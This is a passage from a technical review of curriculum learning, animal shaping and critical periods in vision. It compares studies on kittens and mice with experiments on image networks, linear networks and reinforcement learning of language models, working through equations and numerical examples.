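Wu and colleagues also show how a false benefit can arise. Many of the 180 schedules beat the average ordinary run, but the best of 180 attempts will usually beat an average. To make the comparison fair, they trained 540 ordinary networks, divided them into 180 groups of three and used the best group as the baseline. The apparent advantage disappeared. Earlier studies that tried many curricula and compared the winner with one ordinary run could easily have missed this selection effect.

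Easy-first training did help when training was very short or some labels were wrong. The order made no difference with 17,600 training steps, but easy-first training helped with 1,760 steps and helped more with 352. Wu and colleagues also shuffled between 20% and 80% of the labels, and easy-first training did much better at every level. The explanation is that, at 20% and 60%, the best schedules never used the wrongly labelled images, which the difficulty score had placed at the end. A developer could get the same benefit by cleaning the data.

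The same study suggests why the order of the examples otherwise made so little difference. Networks of similar design learn the images in much the same order even when the examples arrive at random, and easy-first training barely changed that order. Rohde and Plaut had observed something similar with sentences. Only hard-first training substantially changed the order in which networks learned the images, and it did not improve accuracy either.

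Wu and colleagues warn against extending their results to very different kinds of training. Language models already follow a curriculum in the broad sense, since developers put a selected mixture of text at the end, in midtraining, but they choose it largely for its quality and subject matter. An image classifier also gets a correct answer with every example, which an animal in a conditioning experiment does not.

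### A theory of parts and wholes

In *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) analyse a learner that has to acquire several skills and a way of combining them, but learns only from complete successes. Similarly, a laboratory mouse has to learn how a water port works and what a light means before it can perform the task the experimenter cares about.

Their model consists of a teacher, which defines the right answers, and a student, which has to learn them. There are $K$ component tasks. In component $k$, the student sees a list $x_k$ of $N$ random numbers and must answer $+1$ or $-1$. The right answer is the sign of $W_k^*\cdot x_k$, where $W_k^*$ is the teacher's fixed list of weights, and the student answers with weights $W_k$ of its own. The whole task blends the components into one answer:

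$$\tilde y^*=\text{sign}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}V_k^*\,\frac{W_k^*\cdot x_k}{\sqrt N}\Big)$$

The numbers $V^*$ set how much each component counts. The student has its own version, which starts at $V^0$. Lee and colleagues liken this version to attention. Both vectors have a fixed length of 1, so a student that gives more attention to one component has less for the others.

An episode consists of $T$ choices. If the student gets all of them right, it adjusts its weights in favour of those choices; otherwise, it leaves its weights unchanged.

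An untrained student guesses, so it gets each choice right with probability $1/2$ and a whole episode of $T$ choices right with probability $1/2^T$. With eight choices, it gets one episode in 256 right on average and learns nothing from the other 255.

To find out how long this phase lasts, Lee and colleagues follow the match $R$ between the student's weights and the teacher's, which runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one. For a single component, early learning approximately follows

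$$\frac{dR}{dz}\approx\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\Big(\frac12+\frac{R}{\pi}\Big)^{T-1}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $z$ measures time as the number of episodes divided by $N$. The bracket is roughly the chance of getting one choice right. It starts at 1/2, and the exponent makes the initial rate tiny. As $R$ grows, so does the bracket, and the exponent then magnifies every gain. The student makes almost no progress for a long time and then improves quickly. Solving the equation and dropping constants gives the length of the slow phase:

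$$\tau_{\text{component}}\sim\frac{2^{T-2}}{\eta\,(T-2)}$$

Each additional choice comes close to doubling this time when $T$ is large.

Now suppose the student faces the whole task from the start. The product $V_k^0V_k^*$, which is large only if component $k$ matters and the student is already attending to it, slows learning in two ways when it is small. The student's updates to that component contain less useful information, and any improvement in the component does less to make the whole answer right. The time therefore grows with one over the square of the product. There is some compensation, because progress on one component makes complete successes more common and so speeds up the other. With this included, the time for two components is

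$$\tau_{\text{direct}}\sim\frac{2^{T-2}}{\eta\,(T-2)}\cdot\frac{1}{(V_1^0V_1^*)^2+(V_2^0V_2^*)^2}$$

A student that learns the components first avoids this penalty, because each component has its own rewards and attention plays no part. It then has to learn how to combine them, which takes

$$\tau_{\text{combining}}\sim\frac{P_0^{\,2-T}}{\eta\,(T-1)},\qquad P_0=1-\frac1\pi\cos^{-1}\Big(R_0\sum_k V_k^0V_k^*\Big)$$

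$P_0$ is the student's chance of getting a combined choice right when this stage begins, and $R_0$ is how well it has learned the components.

Suppose a student has two near-perfect components, so that $R_0$ is about 1, with eight choices per episode and learning rates of 1. If the products $V_k^0V_k^*$ are 0.10 and 0.15, the student is badly mismatched. It might, for instance, weight the components at about 0.99 and 0.15 when the correct weights are about 0.10 and 0.99.

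Each component takes $2^6/6$, or about 10.7 units of time, so the two together take 21.3. The products add up to 0.25, which makes $P_0$ about 0.58. Combining then takes $0.58^{-6}/7$, or about 3.7 units, for a total of about 25. For the student that starts with the whole task, the squared products add up to 0.0325, so learning takes $10.7/0.0325$, or about 328 units. Teaching the components first is about 13 times as fast.

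The table gives the same calculation for other episode lengths, and for a student whose attention is right from the start.

| Choices per episode | Products $V_k^0V_k^*$ | Components first | Whole task from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 and 0.15 | 5 | 62 |
| 8 | 0.10 and 0.15 | 25 | 328 |
| 12 | 0.10 and 0.15 | 226 | 3,151 |
| 8 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 21 | 21 |

The last row shows that teaching the components separately saves no time when the student already attends to the right things in the right proportions. In this model, shaping mainly helps a student whose attention is misplaced. Lee and colleagues connect this with experiments in which people and rodents start a task biased towards certain features.

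Learning time grows exponentially with episode length either way, because the student has to get all $T$ choices right even while it practises a single component. A real trainer would probably shorten the episodes too. By the same formula, a component takes 2 units with four choices per episode and 10.7 with eight.

These times are rough because each formula omits a constant factor. The formulas for learning a component and for directly learning the whole task omit the same factor, about 7.9, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. The formula for the combining stage omits a different factor, so the ratio of 13 is only a guide to the size of the effect.

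The model also assumes that the components are independent, that each has a separate network, and that the whole is a weighted sum of the components. Because of this independence, it makes no difference in the model which component the student learns first. The model doesn't cover the many real tasks that consist of successive steps. Lee and colleagues suspect that shaping would be even more useful if the components were related, since learning one would help with the next, but they do not show this.

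They also tested whether shaping protects learning against random errors in the updates. It helped in only part of the range they tried. Both students failed when the errors in the updates to the component weights were large, and both succeeded when all the errors were small. The shaped student did better than the other when the component updates were fairly clean and the attention updates were noisy, because the two sources of error affected its learning one at a time rather than together.

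### What mice and rats bring to a task

The weighted sum in this theory is a mathematical convenience, but there is some evidence that brains do something similar. In *Arithmetic value representation for hierarchical behavior composition*, Makino (2022) first trained artificial agents on subtasks and then on a task that combined them. The agents solved the new task by adding together the action values they had learned in the subtasks. They learned it better if their behaviour during the earlier training had been more variable.

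Makino then tested these predictions in mice. Practice on the subtasks helped the mice learn the combined task, and recordings from across the cortex showed a similar combination of values. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance noticed afterwards, because the predictions came from the networks and the results in mice could have contradicted them.

Other researchers have used shaping to make networks into better models of animals. Neuroscientists often train a recurrent network with random initial weights on the same task as an animal and then compare the two. Hocker, Constantinople and Savin (2024), in *Composition of simple computational tasks captures the inductive biases of animals*, see a flaw in this comparison: a rat, unlike the network, has already learned a great deal before it enters the laboratory.

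Hocker and colleagues gave some networks a "kindergarten" of simple tasks whose solutions could be combined into more complex ones. They then trained the networks on a decision task from earlier experiments with rats, in which the best choice depends on a state the animal cannot observe directly. Only networks that had been through kindergarten adopted strategies like those of the rats. Their internal activity was also richer than that of networks trained in other ways, and this richness developed during kindergarten.

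The result suggests that a learner's prior knowledge can determine which solution it finds, as well as how quickly it finds one. It does not establish how the rats acquired their strategies. The researchers chose the kindergarten tasks to imitate abilities a rat might already have, but those abilities could have come from evolution, life in its cage or shaping in the laboratory.

*Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* reports an experiment that changed how mice were prepared for a task in which they judged the timing of odours. Recurrent networks had predicted how a different preparatory task would change the strategy the mice later used. The experimenters gave one group that preparation instead of the standard one, then followed the animals' behaviour and brain activity on the full task for eight days. They conclude that shaping is critical to whether animals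 form the key abstractions of the task. If so, two mice that reach the same score after different shaping may have learned different things, and neuroscientists who treat shaping as a mere preliminary could misread their recordings.

### When the order matters for language models

A language model trained with RLVR is much like the student in Lee and colleagues' theory, since it gets no reward for correct steps if the final answer is wrong. Training that compares several attempts at one problem also needs some of them to succeed and others to fail.

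If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and makes 16 attempts, as in the training of Nemotron 3 Ultra, the chance of such a mixed result is

$$1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16}$$

At a success rate of 50%, almost every group of attempts contains both successes and failures. At 1% or 99%, only about 15% of groups do. Training on problems of medium difficulty therefore wastes far less computation. Clay and colleagues' results with a sparse reward are consistent with this, since the models that never succeeded before training did not improve.

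A fixed list of problems ordered from easy to hard soon goes out of date because the model's success rates change as it learns. Bengio and colleagues anticipated this in 2009 and suggested choosing examples near the edge of the learner's current ability, which is also the purpose of a pass mark in animal training. This is easy in RLVR because the automatic check already measures the model's success rate on every problem during training.

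Splitting a problem into parts can help much more than sorting whole problems. In the earlier 20-step task, a model with 70% accuracy on each step completes the whole task about once in 1,250 attempts, so only about one in 79 groups of 16 attempts contains a success. If the developer can check the task in four pieces of five steps each, the model completes a piece about 17% of the time, and about 95% of groups contain a success it can learn from.

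That calculation assumes that each piece can be checked, which isn't true of many problems, and that the full task uses those pieces. If practice raises the model's accuracy to 95% on each of the task's 20 steps, it will complete all of them in about 36% of its attempts, but if it practises easier problems that call for different steps, it will still succeed only once in 1,250.

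## Critical periods in image-recognition networks

In the early 1960s, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed shut one eye of young kittens and later recorded from single cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Much of the later research on critical periods in vision builds on their findings. Their work also inspired a well-known experiment on neural networks, which used blurred photographs in place of a covered eye.

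### The covered eye

In a normal cat, 84% of these cells respond to either eye. *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited* (Mitchell and Maurer, 2022) reports that when one eye was closed early in life, very few cells responded to it after it was reopened. Three months of closure had no such effect on the one adult cat tested. Kittens with both eyes closed kept far more responsive cells than kittens with one eye closed for the same length of time. Disuse alone cannot explain that difference, so the experimenters proposed that the two eyes compete for connections to each cell and that the open eye wins them.

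In *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure*, Hubel and Wiesel (1970) found that kittens become vulnerable to the closure of one eye quite suddenly, near the start of the fourth week of life. They thought this vulnerability was gone by the end of the third month. But Mitchell and Maurer point out that this end date came from a single animal, which had spent a long time with both eyes open before the recording and may have partly recovered. Later experimenters still found effects when they closed an eye at eight or nine months, but none at a year.

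The start of the critical period is also in doubt. The usual measure compares how strongly each eye drives cortical cells. Gorzek and Trachtenberg argue that closing one eye in the first week after the eyes open can also stunt the cortex's response to the other eye, so the comparison shows no change even though development has gone wrong.

In people, unclear or unequal images in early life can cause amblyopia, which is poor vision, usually in one eye, that remains after the original fault has been corrected. Researchers often study it by following children born with a cataract, a clouded lens, in one eye. If surgeons remove the lens early and the child wears a patch over the good eye for much of the day, the treated eye can reach normal sharpness by 12 months. It falls behind again from about the age of two, which Mitchell and Maurer call a sleeper effect. They also report that losing patterned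 vision at any time in the first ten years or so can do lasting damage to sharpness of sight, even though sharpness is fully mature by six or seven. The vulnerable period for perceiving overall motion ends within about a year of birth, although this ability keeps improving until about age 12.

The period in which an eye can be damaged differs from the period in which it can recover. In one experiment on kittens, researchers opened the deprived eye and covered the other one. At five weeks, this let the deprived eye take over the cortex completely, but at 14 weeks it changed nothing. Another treatment, total darkness, works later. *Fast Recovery of the Amblyopic Eye Acuity of Kittens* describes three animals that had one eye closed for a week at 30 days old and then spent ten days in the dark at about three months. According to Mitchell and Maurer, vision in the deprived eye returns to normal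 about a week after such treatment. The treatment stops working at around 190 days.

Vision can improve even in adults. Some people with amblyopia see better with the weak eye after losing the good one, which suggests that the connections were there but suppressed. In one study, seven adults born with cataracts in both eyes played an action video game for 40 hours. Most then saw more sharply for at least nine months, though their sight never became normal. Whether the damage counts as permanent therefore depends partly on which treatments people have tried.

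### Blurred images in the first epochs

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) asked whether a network would respond to early deprivation as a kitten does. They used a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. The first layers typically detect edges and other local detail, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. The network had to sort small photographs (32 by 32 pixels) from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes such as cats and lorries.

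For the first $t_0$ epochs, the network trained on images blurred by shrinking them to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again. It then trained on the sharp images for another 160 epochs. A control network ($t_0 = 0$) trained only on the sharp images, for 160 epochs.

The network caught up if the blur ended early, but if the blur lasted beyond epoch 40 to 60, final accuracy was much lower, and in the worst cases the network made three times as many errors as the control. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it began late.

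Achille and colleagues then varied the deficit and the network, with these results.

| Change | Lasting harm |
|---|---|
| Images upside down instead of blurred | Almost none |
| Class labels shuffled instead | Almost none |
| Images replaced by random noise | Less than with blur |
| More layers | More |
| ResNet-18, a network with shortcuts between layers | Yes, with a sharper cut-off |
| Network without filters, trained on handwritten digits | Yes |
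| Constant learning rate | Yes, but the blur has to last longer |
| Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight | Similar to the main result |

Turning the images upside down changes where things are but leaves edges and textures intact, so most of what the network has learned remains useful. Shuffling the labels mainly requires the last layer to change. Blur, however, removes fine detail. A network trained on blurred images for too long developed only smooth filters in its first layer, and it failed to develop filters for fine detail after the switch to sharp images.

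Noise does less harm than blur, even though it contains no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues attribute this to the network learning from blurred images, falsely, that the world has no fine structure. They compare training on noise with raising cats in the dark, which prolongs the critical period and harms the cats less than being raised in the light with a deficit.

The network and kitten curves measure different things, although they look alike. The kitten curve for longer deprivation shows sharpness of sight when the eye was opened, before any recovery, while the network curve shows accuracy after 160 epochs of recovery. Mitchell and Maurer report that kittens improve substantially after the eye opens, even when it has been closed from near birth to four months, so a kitten curve drawn after recovery would show a smaller deficit.

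The network also has no second eye. Achille and colleagues wanted to imitate cataracts, but they found too little animal data on them and compared the network with kittens that had one eye closed. However, blurring every image is closer to a cataract in both eyes, and much of the damage in the kittens seems to come from competition with the open eye. Achille and colleagues don't present their network as a model of the brain. They claim that critical periods can arise from learning itself, without the biochemical changes that biologists usually use to explain them. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't show how much of the kitten's critical period has the same origin.

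### What Fisher information measures

To find out what changes inside the network, Achille and colleagues used Fisher information, which measures how much the output changes when someone nudges the weights. For an image $x$, the network gives each label $y$ a probability $p_w(y|x)$, where $w$ stands for the weights. If the nudge is a small change $\delta w$, the average difference between the old and new probabilities is approximately

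$$\tfrac12\,\delta w^{\top} F\,\delta w$$

Here the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. The full matrix is too large to compute, so the experimenters used the sum of its diagonal entries:

$$\operatorname{tr}(F)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y|x)}\big\|\nabla_w\log p_w(y|x)\big\|^2$$

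For example, suppose a network has a single weight $w$, receives an input of 1 and answers "yes" with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. Its Fisher information is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at $w=0$, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely. It falls to 0.105 at $w=2$ and 0.007 at $w=5$, where the probability of "yes" is above 99%, because a small change in the weight barely changes a probability that is already close to 1.

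In the image network, Fisher information rose steeply during the first epochs and then fell, while accuracy kept improving slowly. Achille and colleagues interpret this as a phase of building strong connections followed by a phase of pruning, and compare it to the young brain, which forms too many connections and then removes some. They argue that after the pruning the network can no longer shift resources between layers, which they call a loss of "information plasticity".

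Fisher information was high at about the same epochs in which a 40-epoch blur did the most harm. The match is interesting because Fisher information was measured in a network that never saw a blurred image, while the harm was measured from the final accuracy of separate networks that did. But the experimenters matched the curves with a formula that had three adjustable constants, which is fairly easy to do when each curve rises once and falls once. They also didn't change the Fisher information directly to see whether the critical period moved. As the one-weight network shows, Fisher information can fall simply because a network's predictions have become confident, which doesn't necessarily mean the network has lost the ability to learn.

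The results for separate layers are more informative. A network trained on sharp images relied mostly on its middle layers. One that saw blurred images until epoch 100 relied on its top layers, and its middle layers stayed underdeveloped afterwards. When the blur ended earlier, the network partly reorganised. Training on upside-down images, which does no lasting harm, didn't change how much the network relied on each layer. These results connect the damage to the kind of detail that was missing, but they don't fully explain why the network couldn't repair it.

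### Restoring the learning rate

A simpler explanation is that the learning rate had already fallen by the time the sharp images were introduced. In the main experiment, it started at 0.05 and fell by 3% every epoch, so a network trained on blurred images for 60 epochs started on sharp ones at a rate of about 0.008. It then trained on sharp images for 160 epochs, as many as the control, but its learning rates over those epochs add up to only 16% of the control's total. After 100 epochs of blurred images, they add up to 5%.

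Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested this by repeating the experiment with ResNet-18, whose learning rate started at 0.1 and fell at the same 3% per epoch. He found the same loss of accuracy, but it almost disappeared when he reset the rate to 0.1 at the switch to sharp images. The higher the restored rate, the better the network recovered. When he set the rate to 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of blur, below its scheduled value, the network did worse than with no adjustment. Restoring the rate also completely removed the related loss of accuracy that follows early training on a small part of the data.

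This is better evidence about the cause than the match with Fisher information, because Pawlak altered the learning rate directly. But it has to be reconciled with the earlier finding that the harm also appears at a constant learning rate. Achille and colleagues concluded from that finding that a falling rate could not be the explanation.

The constant learning rate for CIFAR-10 was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in the main experiment. The main schedule takes about 128 epochs to fall that far, so the constant-rate network took steps throughout training that were as small as the main network's late ones. The control shows that the harm can occur without a falling rate. It doesn't show whether the harm would also occur at a constant rate of, say, 0.05, and Pawlak suggests that a low or fixed rate can itself trap a network in a poor solution. The digit network is somewhat harder for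 him to explain, since it showed the harm at a constant rate of 0.005. The Adam result is hard to compare with these results because Adam rescales every step.

Achille and colleagues overstated the damage when they wrote that no amount of further training could repair it. By the end of the 160 epochs on sharp images, the learning rate had fallen to less than 1% of its value when the blur ended, so extra epochs on that schedule could hardly have changed anything. With a different schedule, most of the damage was reversible, which makes the window a sensitive period in the sense used here. The kittens that recovered after ten days in the dark are a fair parallel, at least in behaviour.

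Pawlak's results don't fully refute the original claim, because a small gap remained after the blur even with the full rate restored, and the tests covered only one kind of network and one dataset. The remedy also saves no training, since it takes 160 epochs of sharp images at the full schedule, and a new network would reach the same or slightly better accuracy in that time. A developer who discovers that the early data were bad might as well start again, unless the early training also taught the network something worth keeping.

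Pawlak also degraded the images of only some classes. Overall accuracy stayed high, but the finished network often mistook images from the clean classes for ones from the classes it had first seen degraded. When half of the classes had been degraded, it mistook images from each half for images from the other, but did not confuse the clean classes with one another more than usual. He concludes that this kind of damage is harder to notice and harder to repair by restoring the learning rate, although he gives no figures for recovery with and without that remedy.

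### When early blur helps

Healthy babies start life with blurred vision, a deficit much like the one in these experiments. At 20 feet, a newborn sees at best about as much detail as an adult sees at 600 feet. In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018) suggest that this early blur is useful. Children who have had cataracts removed often find it hard to judge how the parts of a face are arranged. The usual explanation is that they missed a critical period for learning faces. Vogelsang and colleagues propose instead that they missed the blurry stage. Their eyes had matured by the time of the operation, so their first view of the world was too sharp.

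Researchers trained a convolutional network on faces, first blurred and then sharp. Its filters came to cover larger areas of the image, and it recognised faces better across a range of resolutions. The National Eye Institute, which funded the work, said that children might benefit from a more gradual improvement in vision after cataract surgery.

Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the experiment and disagreed. On sharp test images, the network trained only on sharp faces did better than the one that started with blur. The blurred start won only when the score also included blurred test images, which the other network had not been trained on. They therefore trained another network on a mix of blurred and sharp faces throughout, and it beat the blurred start at every level of blur. Training on mixed images for 500 epochs also gave better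 results than training on pure blur for 250 epochs and then on mixed images for 500. The larger filters didn't help either, as the features of the sharp-only network were more useful for recognising new faces. This network experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that children need a blurry start, whatever the clinical evidence may show.

The benefit also depends on what the network has to recognise. Jang (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence of blurry to clear*, found that networks trained on increasingly sharp images of faces could still recognise blurred faces after training. Networks trained the same way on objects lost this ability because they gradually shifted towards relying on fine detail.

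One way to prevent that loss is to keep showing some blurred images. Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 13 epochs with strong blur, 27 with weaker blur and 160 in which only about a fifth of the images were blurred. Average error on images corrupted by noise, weather effects and similar distortions fell by up to 8.3%, while accuracy on clean images dropped slightly. Raj and Gandhi call the critical-period hypothesis "incomplete" for this reason. Their result conflicts with the 2017 experiment less than it first appears to, because their first 40 epochs of blur end just where the harm began to show in that experiment, and the blurred images in the last stage make the method partly a form of mixed training.

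Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated infancy in more detail. They used published measurements of people to work out how sharpness, colour vision and contrast sensitivity develop from birth to age 25, and changed the training images to match. In the main version, each epoch represented two months of life. To imitate low contrast sensitivity, they split each image into coarse to fine patterns and deleted the weakest ones, deleting fewer as the simulated child grew up.

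Lu and colleagues tested the networks with pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the skin of an elephant. Adults go by shape about 96% of the time. An ordinary network trained on 1.5 million photographs did so 34% of the time and recognised 63% of normal test images. The version of the developmental method tuned for accuracy raised these figures to 70% and 65%. A more balanced version reached 83% for shape but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. It was also about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on images with the highest levels of noise, blur and bad weather.

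Blur mattered less than expected. In a smaller experiment, the full method gave a shape score of 85%. Contrast alone gave 73%, and blur alone 41%, only slightly more than the 34% from ordinary training. Blur probably had less effect because it keeps all the coarse patterns, including faint ones that carry little information about shape, while the contrast step keeps the strong patterns that outline whole objects. The preference for shape was also weaker when Lu and colleagues presented the same stages of development in random order.

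Early blur probably pushes the network towards broad features both in the experiments where it does harm and in those where it helps. Achille and colleagues found smooth filters, and Vogelsang and colleagues found large ones. Achille's team tested the network only on sharp, undamaged images, where missing detail lowers accuracy, especially in photographs just 32 pixels wide. The studies that report a benefit mostly tested other abilities, such as recognising damaged images or identifying objects by shape.

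Timing and severity also matter. In the successful schedules, the degradation eases gradually, leaving the network time to learn fine detail. Pawlak found that more severe degradation generally left a larger gap, while early changes to brightness or colour saturation did no measurable harm. He also found that heavy blurring and pixelation eventually did more damage than heavy noise, which fits the earlier result that a misleading image can be worse than a meaningless one.

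If a high learning rate can undo the harm of early blur, it may also undo the benefit. Raj and Gandhi saw something similar when their networks quickly became worse at recognising blurred images once training moved on to sharp ones. They therefore kept some blurred images in training until the end.

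## Why early learning can be hard to undo

Restoring the learning rate repaired most of the harm that early blur did to image networks. That doesn't explain why a few weeks with one eye closed can affect a cat for life, or why early training can also harm networks trained only on clean data.

Early learning can interfere with later learning in three ways. The learner may be unable to learn the new material, so it keeps making errors even on its training examples. It may learn the material but take longer. Or it may fit every training example, perhaps quickly, but do worse on new examples than a learner without the early training. Experimenters can tell these apart by measuring training and test errors separately and by training for longer, but many report only one number.

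### How the brain opens and closes the window

The cortex becomes more plastic after its earliest stage of development. *Mouse vision as a gateway for understanding how experience shapes neural circuits* puts the mouse's critical period for eye closure at about 20 to 32 days after birth, starting roughly a week after the eyes open. Hensch (2018), in *Factors that Initiate and Terminate Critical Periods*, attributes the start of the critical period to the maturing of parvalbumin cells, fast-firing neurons that inhibit their neighbours.

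Experimenters have tested this by changing the inhibition directly. Benzodiazepines, sedative drugs that strengthen inhibition, make the critical period start earlier, as do growth factors that make the parvalbumin cells mature early. Mice that lack Gad65, an enzyme that helps make the main inhibitory transmitter, have weaker inhibition and do not enter the critical period on time. *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* describes the delay as permanent, while *Mouse vision as a gateway for understanding how experience shapes neural circuits* says that the period never opens. Hensch describes mice without the protein NARP that also fail to enter it unless experimenters strengthen the parvalbumin cells' output or the signals that drive those cells.

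Several "molecular brakes" then close the period. A mesh called the perineuronal net forms around the parvalbumin cells and limits how much their connections can rewire. At about the same time, a protein called Lynx1 appears in the visual cortex and dampens the response to acetylcholine, a transmitter involved in attention. According to *Early life adversity shapes neural circuit function during sensitive postnatal developmental periods*, removing the nets in adult rats makes the cortex vulnerable to eye closure again. Hensch reports that mice without Lynx1 can recover sharp vision after eye closure at any age. Darkness, which worked on the three kittens, makes parvalbumin cells less excitable, and experimenters can cancel its effect by strengthening the signals that excite those cells.

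Breaking down the nets may not fully restore plasticity. *Synaptic and Circuit Mechanisms Shaping Neurodevelopmental and Psychiatric Outcomes* describes the effect as a partial return to the juvenile state. Adults also keep some plasticity without any treatment. Hensch notes that closing an adult's eye can still shift the cortex towards the other eye, though the shift is smaller and slower and may require a longer closure. Researchers who end an experiment too soon could mistake this slow learning for no learning.

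These experiments are good evidence about cause. They also suggest that the adult cortex keeps much of its capacity to change and actively suppresses it. An ordinary network has no comparable mechanism. The closest equivalent is a falling learning rate, which also limits change regardless of what the network has learned, and which an engineer can reverse.

Brakes explain when the cortex can change, but not why the closed eye loses connections while the open eye gains them. Hubel and Wiesel attributed this to competition between the two eyes, and *Critical period regulation* (Hensch, 2004) includes competition between inputs among the general principles of critical periods.

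### Two pathways competing for one feature

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, show that competition can produce a critical period in a system with no brakes at all. Their network has two pathways, A and B, which stand for the two eyes. Both receive the input $x$, and the output $y$ is the sum of what they produce:

$$y=\big(W_A^{D}\cdots W_A^{2}W_A^{1}+W_B^{D}\cdots W_B^{2}W_B^{1}\big)\,x$$

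Each $W$ is a table of weights for one layer, and $D$ is the number of layers in a pathway. The network is linear, so its units only multiply and add.

Mathematically, the task breaks down into independent features. Each has a strength $s$, and the two pathways' contributions, $a$ and $b$, must add up to it. If all the layers in a pathway start equally strong, the equations for gradient descent reduce to

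$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=D\,a^{2-2/D}\,(s-a-b),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=D\,b^{2-2/D}\,(s-a-b)$$

Here $t$ is training time and $\tau$ is a constant that sets the speed. The bracket is the remaining error, which is the same for both pathways, while the term in front of it depends on the pathway's own strength. With two layers the exponent is 1, so each pathway learns at a rate proportional to its current strength times the remaining error. Strength matters because the layers multiply one another, so a change to one layer has little effect while the other layer's weights are close to zero.

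Suppose the feature has a strength of 10 and both pathways start at 0.1. In small discrete steps, the two-layer rule for A becomes

$$a \leftarrow a+0.1\,a\,(10-a-b)$$

and B follows the same rule. Now close B for the first three updates, so that its weights stay fixed.

| Update | Error before the update | A afterwards | B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1, B closed | 9.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
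| 2, B closed | 9.70 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 3, B closed | 9.51 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 9.14 | 1.46 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 8.35 | 2.67 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 6.98 | 4.54 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 4.87 | 6.75 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 2.37 | 8.34 | 1.10 |
| End | 0 | 8.84 | 1.16 |

Without the closure, each pathway would have finished at 5. Once B reopens, both pathways grow by the same factor at every update, so A remains 7.6 times as strong. Together they soon remove the error, and B stops growing. Closing B after that point has no effect, because the error is already zero and A would not grow any further.

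Depth increases the effect of the head start. With three layers the exponent is 4/3, so the stronger pathway also grows by a larger factor at each step. When both pathways are learning, the quantity $b^{-1/3}-a^{-1/3}$ stays constant, which determines the final split. From the same starting values of 0.76 and 0.10, B finishes at only 0.28 with three layers and 0.18 with four.

Kleinman and colleagues checked the equations by training a network with four layers in each pathway at a constant learning rate. When they closed pathway B for the first 150 epochs, pathway A took over every feature. When they closed B for 150 epochs starting at epoch 400, A took over only the four weakest features, which the network had not yet learned. Closing B from epoch 750 made almost no difference. Networks with non-linear units behaved similarly.

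Kleinman and colleagues also imitated a 1972 experiment by the anatomist R. W. Guillery, who closed one eye of an animal and damaged a small area of the retina in the other. They describe the closed eye as later taking over only the part of the scene that the damaged area would have covered. In their version, they closed pathway B for 200 epochs and permanently prevented pathway A from representing one feature. B learned only that feature. The match is less surprising than it looks because only B could remove the remaining error. Guillery's title also refers to cell growth in the geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, which is a less direct measure of what an eye has learned.

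The equations also fit the finding that kittens with both eyes closed keep more responsive cells than kittens with one eye closed. If both pathways stop learning for the same length of time, neither gets a head start, and they later share the feature equally.

But they do not fit what happens when an experimenter later covers the good eye. If A's output disappeared at the end of the example, the error would jump to 8.84, and B would start to grow about ten times as fast as it did at the beginning. Removing A's output would work at any age, whereas covering the good eye worked in kittens at five weeks but not at 14 weeks. Competition could therefore explain which eye loses, but the loss must last for some other reason, such as the molecular brakes.

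The two-pathway network as a whole loses no performance, because it always ends up with the same outputs. To study lasting harm to performance, Kleinman and colleagues used a different task, in which a single-pathway network had to fill in the gaps in a 100 × 100 table from 2,000 known entries. It trained first on a table made from ten underlying patterns, then on one made from five. After a long first stage, networks with two or three layers filled in the second table less accurately than networks that had trained on it alone. Many tables fit so few entries, so the network could match them while keeping patterns left over from the first stage. With 3,000 or more entries the harm disappeared, so the long first stage had led the networks to a worse solution without removing their ability to learn the second table.

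### Starting from an earlier network

Similar harm occurs even when the early data are good. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on a random half of CIFAR-10 and then on the whole dataset. Engineers call this a warm start, and it ought to save time when new data keep arriving. Ash and Adams compared these networks with others trained on the whole dataset from random weights.

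The warm-started networks fitted the training images as well as the randomly initialised ones, and did so faster, but they did worse on new images. With the Adam optimiser, ResNet-18 scored 74.4% after a warm start and 78.0% from random weights. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%. Even a few epochs of training on the first half of the data were enough to lower accuracy on new images. A model with only one layer of weights was hardly affected by warm-starting.

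Ash and Adams also varied the learning rate and the batch size. Some warm-started networks then did as well as fresh ones, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights also bore little relation to their starting weights, so they had effectively lost what they learned in the first round. Pawlak's remedy for early blur has the same drawback.

Their own remedy, "shrink and perturb", keeps more of the earlier learning. Before each new round, it changes every weight $\theta$ to

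$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta+p$$

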